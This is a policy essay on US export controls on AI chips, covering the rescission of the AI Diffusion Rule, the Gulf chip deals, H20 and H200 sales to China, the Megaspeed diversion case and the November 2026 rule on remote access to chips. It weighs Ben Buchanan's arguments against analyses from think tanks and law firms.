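By April 2025, seven Republican senators had urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Among AI developers, Anthropic had asked the Trump administration to keep the export controls. Global Cyber Strategies' *What Comes After the AI Diffusion Rule* argued that some companies on the other side used talk of China and national security to sell officials on what they already wanted, such as looser export controls. It may be right about their motives, but Smith's argument about 5G and Anthropic's argument both have to be judged on their merits.

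In RAND's view, more chips let a country use AI more widely across its economy. If RAND is right, keeping chips from leaking to China is worthwhile even when China can already train good models. This also helps the rule's defenders justify the checks on diversion, but it is much weaker support for the rule's limits on how many chips a trustworthy company in Poland could own.

### The withdrawal

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia and the middle-group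 countries had raised similar objections. BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

BIS announced three pieces of guidance the same day. One warned companies about the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. According to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, the Ascend 910 allegedly violates US export controls. Another warned of the consequences of letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese AI models, and the last advised companies on how to spot diversion. Both administrations worried about diversion and Chinese competition, but Biden's BIS would have limited how many American chips a country could buy, while Trump's tried to make Huawei's chips risky to use.

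Buchanan's defense at Johns Hopkins came five weeks before the withdrawal. The first of his main interviews and essays after the withdrawal came in July and was about the H20.

### Unenforced but still on the books

BIS announced the rule's withdrawal in a press release, which cannot repeal a regulation, and was slow to repeal it formally. In June 2025, Felice Laird, a former Commerce official who advises exporters, told a government advisory committee, "Either fix it or don't," and said she would advise companies to follow the rules as published, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025).

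*BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) noted that, according to the official agenda for that spring, BIS intended to rescind "portions" of the rule. In February 2026, BIS sent a draft replacement to the White House budget office for review. Tom's Hardware reported that the draft would have required investments from foreign companies and that it disappeared from the government's tracking system in March without explanation. An American official told Reuters that the draft had never got beyond an early stage.

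Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release itself counted as a rule. An agency must send a new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can then vote it down. The Commerce Department argued that it had only started a process and told the public how it would use its discretion in the meantime.

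GAO agreed with part of this in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), decided on May 12. The planned repeal was not final, so Congress had nothing to review yet, and the diffusion rule remained legally in effect. But the order not to enforce it was final, applied to everyone, and counted as a rule, so BIS should have sent it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury reported that BIS had not done so and warned exporters that they could still face some legal risk, because the government has five years to bring a case under the export-control law.

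Companies were also confused about older rules, and asked whether BIS was still enforcing its 2023 requirement for a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned firms in other countries. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that it was, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

The worldwide license requirement was still in the regulations that July, but BIS wrote that it was enforcing the requirement only for certain countries of concern and for companies based in China and other embargoed countries. This roughly matched the coverage of the 2023 controls. BIS was not enforcing the rule but had not repealed it as of August 26, 2026, when a copy of the regulations on the website CustomsMobile still contained filing instructions for the country caps.

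The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers made a more formal change. It restored the earlier license requirements for countries of concern and added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). All five had been in the middle group of Biden's diffusion rule, which the Trump administration had rejected eighteen months earlier.

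### The Gulf deals

President Trump toured the Middle East in May 2025, around the time of the withdrawal. Several large deals to supply AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE followed, according to ORF America's *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*. The Biden administration had already brokered an agreement between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company.

Dropping the diffusion rule removed the planned caps on the two countries, but exporters still needed licenses under the 2023 controls. In July 2026, BIS lifted that requirement for selected buyers in the UAE (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). It cited the UAE's close military ties with the United States, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's own export controls. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE.

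CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* lists the buyers as the Emirati government, G42, the related company Core42, and the American companies Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies in the UAE still need either a license or BIS's approval to join the list.

Buchanan wanted the government to consider where chips go, who receives them, and how many are sent. The list covers the first two but sets no limit on quantity. Under the diffusion rule, the UAE would have had a basic cap of about 50,000 H100s, or 100,000 with assurances, plus whatever approved operators chose to build there. BIS now relies much more on its trust in the buyers. The two Emirati companies' approval expires on April 6, 2027, and they will have to apply again unless they have become American companies by then.

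## The fight over H20 and H200 sales to China

In April 2025, a month before it dropped the diffusion rule, the Trump administration tightened the controls on China by requiring a license for Nvidia's H20. By the end of the year, it had agreed to let Chinese companies buy both the H20 and the H200, a much more powerful chip. Buchanan wrote a New York Times essay against each approval. He warned that the sales would let large numbers of chips into China, but the Chinese government kept the chips out through most of 2026.

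### The H20, blocked and then allowed

Before the April decision, the think tank IFP counted more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, awaiting export to Chinese buyers including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

The Commerce Department acted in response to DeepSeek's success that January, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025). Nvidia took a charge of more than $5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for a reversal. In July, after he met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licenses. The administration later asked for 15 percent of the revenue.

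Few sales followed. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia told investors it had sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter ending in October 2025.

### Why a slow chip can be good at inference

The speed at which a chip can reread a model's weights limits how many tokens, or short pieces of text, it can produce each second. Suppose the weights take up 70 gigabytes. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can go through them at most 48 times a second and produce at most 48 tokens. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, which allows 57. Nvidia's published specifications give these figures:

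| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB per second) | Most tokens per second, one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,370 | 96 | 4.0 | 57 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 80 | 3.35 | 48 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 | 69 |

The H20 is therefore about 19 percent faster than the H100 at this task, with less than a sixth of its processing power.

That holds for one request at a time. A company with many users can have the chip read the weights once to produce everyone's next token, which makes processing power matter more. At 8 bits per weight, the example model has 70 billion weights, and each token needs about two operations per weight, or 140 billion. That limits the H20 to about 2,100 tokens a second across all users and the H100 to about 14,000. On these simplified numbers, the H100 overtakes the H20 at around 45 simultaneous requests. Long conversations shift the balance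 back toward the H20, because the chip also has to read each user's earlier text from memory.

Buchanan wrote in July that the H20 outperforms the H100 at inference. He was right about some kinds of inference, but the H100 would work better for a busy server handling short questions.

### Buchanan's July essay

In his New York Times essay *America Will Come to Regret Selling A.I. Chips to China*, Buchanan called the H20 decision "a profound mistake" that gave up America's greatest leverage in AI for one company's short-term profits. He cited a forecast that inference would make up more than 70 percent of AI computing needs by 2026, so a chip that was poor at training could still matter a great deal. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted the essay as *Ceding leverage*.

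Evidence from Chinese companies supports him on this. Zhipu AI had so little computing capacity after a release in December 2025 that it cut new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 percent of the previous daily number, according to the Asia Society, and DeepSeek's service often slowed under load. A good inference chip also helps with part of training, because during reinforcement learning a model has to write large numbers of practice answers, which requires inference.

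Buchanan also argued that the memory and other parts in each H20 could have gone into H100s for American companies. An H20 holds 96 gigabytes of memory and an H100 holds 80, so the memory in 1.3 million H20s would have supplied about 1.56 million H100s. This is a good argument about future production, but it is weaker for chips Nvidia had already made, since the $5 billion charge suggests that the company could not easily find another use for all of them.

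On the military danger, he wrote that Chinese military suppliers prefer Nvidia chips and use AI trained on American ones. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, cites dozens of Chinese army tenders for tools built on DeepSeek's models. The tenders show that the army wants AI from a civilian company that relied on American chips, but not how much worse the army's tools would be without those chips, which is harder to establish.

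Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration also objected to the sales, calling them "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Phenomenal World also noted that no major technology company had dared to propose selling leading AI hardware to China when the administration asked for ideas that March.

### The H200 and the 25 percent fee

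In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking a 25 percent cut. In their Times essay that month, Buchanan and Pottinger wrote that national security should not have a price, "let alone such a low one". They described the H200 as about six times as powerful as the H20.

The H200 has a TPP of 15,800 and the H20 has 2,370, a ratio of 6.7, so their figure is right and slightly conservative. TPP measures processing power, which matters most for training. The H200's memory is only 1.2 times as fast as the H20's. It follows from Buchanan's own explanation of the H20 that a Chinese company would gain much more from the H200 in training than in answering one user at a time.

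BIS wrote the new policy into a rule in January 2026. The rule replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review and capped exports to China at 50 percent of sales to American customers. IAPS estimated that this would allow exports of about 890,000 chips and raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected level for the year. The 25 percent became a tariff, which the government can collect because the chips must enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

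### What China bought

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Each could buy up to 100,000 H200s. But CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that in January 2026 Chinese customs officials told shipping agents the chips were "not permitted" to enter, and the Chinese government told companies to stop ordering them.

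Beijing relaxed its stance slightly in the summer. By late August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what Washington would have allowed them, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). Most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

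About 600,000 Nvidia chips were waiting in Hong Kong in early November, according to two unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported licensed sales to China, which were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25 and less than $0.9 billion in the quarter before. Even at the H20's price of about $12,000, the total would have bought only about 270,000 chips, and the H200 is the better chip. Either the stockpile was smaller than the sources believed, or Nvidia had not yet booked most of it as sold.

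On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She did not explain why.

The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centers that quarter. A 25 percent tariff on it would come to about $600 million. Buchanan had long said that Nvidia could prosper without China, and these results support that for now. He also feared that the H200 would greatly help Chinese AI. That had not happened by December 2026 because so few of the chips had entered China, but it still could. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, American export law already treats them as being in China, and Beijing could release them at any time. IAPS estimates that this would raise China's processing power by roughly 170 percent.

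### How many chips China can make

Both Times essays compare Chinese production of about 200,000 AI chips a year with more than 10 million on the US side. The lower number came from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Buchanan presented it as China's total. Huawei is the largest Chinese producer but has several domestic competitors, so the real total was probably higher.

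The December essay added that China would produce only 1 to 3 percent as much computing power as American companies. 200,000 chips is 2 percent of 10 million, and Chinese chips are weaker, so those figures alone imply less than 2 percent of the computing power. The top of the range must reflect higher Chinese output.

A 2026 estimate agrees with the range. The Hudson Institute, which favors the controls, cited projected output of 62,000 to 160,000 chips from Huawei and about 6.89 million from the American side. It counted both in equivalents of the B300, a newer Nvidia chip, to correct for differences in quality. Huawei's output would be 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the American total.

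But production is a poor guide to how much computing power Chinese companies can use, because they also import chips, smuggle them and rent them abroad. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compared the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies. It estimated that the United States would have about six or seven times as much in 2027 if policy stayed loose. Chinese companies would then have around 15 percent of the American total, several times what the production figures suggest. Buchanan's numbers show how badly China needs foreign chips, but they don't measure the American lead in computing power.

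### Would sales keep China dependent?

The administration mainly argued that the sales would keep China reliant on American technology. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American products, while holding back the best chips. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued that keeping Nvidia out would give Huawei the whole Chinese market. According to the Daily Herald, Huang had warned for years that China would respond to the controls by developing its own chips, and that the United States might then lose its central place in the world's AI industry.

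Brookings made the most careful version of this case. It accepted that Huawei was already investing heavily, but expected a shortage of American chips to bring Huawei more customers and lead it to invest even more. Huawei also sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and AI will increasingly run partly on such devices. Countries that already use a lot of Huawei equipment might prefer Huawei data centers too, unless American chips were clearly better. Brookings therefore wanted the US to allow sales of good chips to China, though not the best ones, so that Huawei would have less reason to catch up.

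Buchanan and Pottinger replied that China buys foreign technology only until it can make its own, and then pushes the foreign companies out. They said China had done this with solar panels, electric vehicles and telecommunications. Within days of the H200 announcement, there were reports that China would put another $70 billion into chip production, and the state-controlled Global Times wrote that Nvidia's chips would serve only until domestic ones were ready.

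Events in 2026 mostly support this reply. A government that wanted to depend on Nvidia would not have stopped 600,000 H200s at the border, or even a third as many, while its companies were short of computing power. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

Supporters of the sales can answer that the controls themselves made China want self-sufficiency in chips. AI Central, a newsletter, argued that each American reversal showed Chinese planners that Washington could cut off their supply at any time, and CSIS also concluded that the controls had sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency. The controls may well have had that effect. But in that case the sales came too late to reverse it, and Chinese planners were unlikely to change their minds over an offer that Washington could withdraw after the next election.

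Rhodium's projections help to show how much turns on this. They give the American lead in computing power in 2030 under two policies:

| Growth of Chinese chipmaking | Trump sells more and lets China rent from American cloud companies | Strict controls on sales, smuggling and rental |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5 times | 17 times |
| Strong | 3 times | 5 times |

Even if the critics are entirely right that strict controls make Chinese chipmaking succeed and that sales would have kept it weak, the American lead in 2030 would be about fivefold under either policy, and it would have been larger under strict controls in the years before. If the controls help Chinese chipmaking less than the critics claim, the lead in 2030 would also be larger under strict controls. The critics' best reply is that the comparison should extend past 2030, because by then China would have a strong chip industry that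 it might not have built otherwise and could sell chips to the rest of the world, as Brookings fears.

An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) called chip denial "a speed bump" that delays China without stopping it. Buchanan could accept that description, since he defends the controls as a way to buy time.

### Megaspeed and chips outside China

The license figures leave out chips that Chinese companies get through other countries. According to Digital Journal's *AI and spies* (2026), Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company founded in 2023, became the best-known case after the New York Times reported on October 29, 2026, that officials suspected it of steering Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned on November 12 in a scandal over his relationship with a woman linked to Megaspeed, and Nvidia had reinstated him by November 23, according to the same source.

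Dubitsky (2026), in *Nvidia*, a blog post highly critical of the company, writes that Bloomberg found in customs records that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had received about 136,000 Nvidia processors worth at least $4.6 billion. That is more than Nvidia earned from licensed H200 sales in the two quarters to October. Moving the chips into China without a license would be diversion, but Chinese companies could also have used them over the internet while they stayed in Malaysia, which the industry generally treated as legal.

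Commerce Department investigators had been looking at Megaspeed since 2024. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) relays the Times's account that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing Kessler's permission, and that the case later moved to the Justice Department. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", and no charges were public by December 1. On November 23 the department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, which bars sales to them without a license. Rhodium reports that the department had held back Megaspeed's listing for months.

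Nobody has proved diversion in this case, but an inquiry ran for two years while chips worth billions of dollars went to one suspected buyer. That is a serious problem for Buchanan's position, because he had told ChinaTalk that weak enforcement was the best argument against the controls and that the government could fix it.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed much of the rental route in a rule that took effect on November 19. According to its own announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. BIS set the threshold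 at a combined TPP of 12 million:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

Morrison Foerster explains that data centers that work together over a network count as one, and the rule also applies if an owner later switches its chips to Chinese customers. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

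With 760 H100s, DeepSeek would have needed about five months to train V3, compared with less than two on the chips it used. The limit is therefore a real obstacle to training large models abroad. It may be easier to get around for inference, since a company can spread its users over several unconnected data centers. A middleman can also hide the Chinese customers, which weakens the requirement that the exporter know about them.

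According to the Hudson Institute, executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that a shortage of advanced chips is the main thing holding them back. Losing rented chips abroad would therefore probably hurt Chinese developers. Rhodium estimates that strictly enforcing this rule and ending both smuggling and H200 licenses would raise the American lead in 2027 from six times to twelve times. Rhodium considers a muddled policy more likely, because Trump worries about Chinese retaliation and his advisers disagree.

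Some members of Congress want to go further. The Chip Security Act, a March 2026 bill, would require tracking technology in exported chips, according to AI Central. BIS could then see when a processor sold to Malaysia turned up in China.
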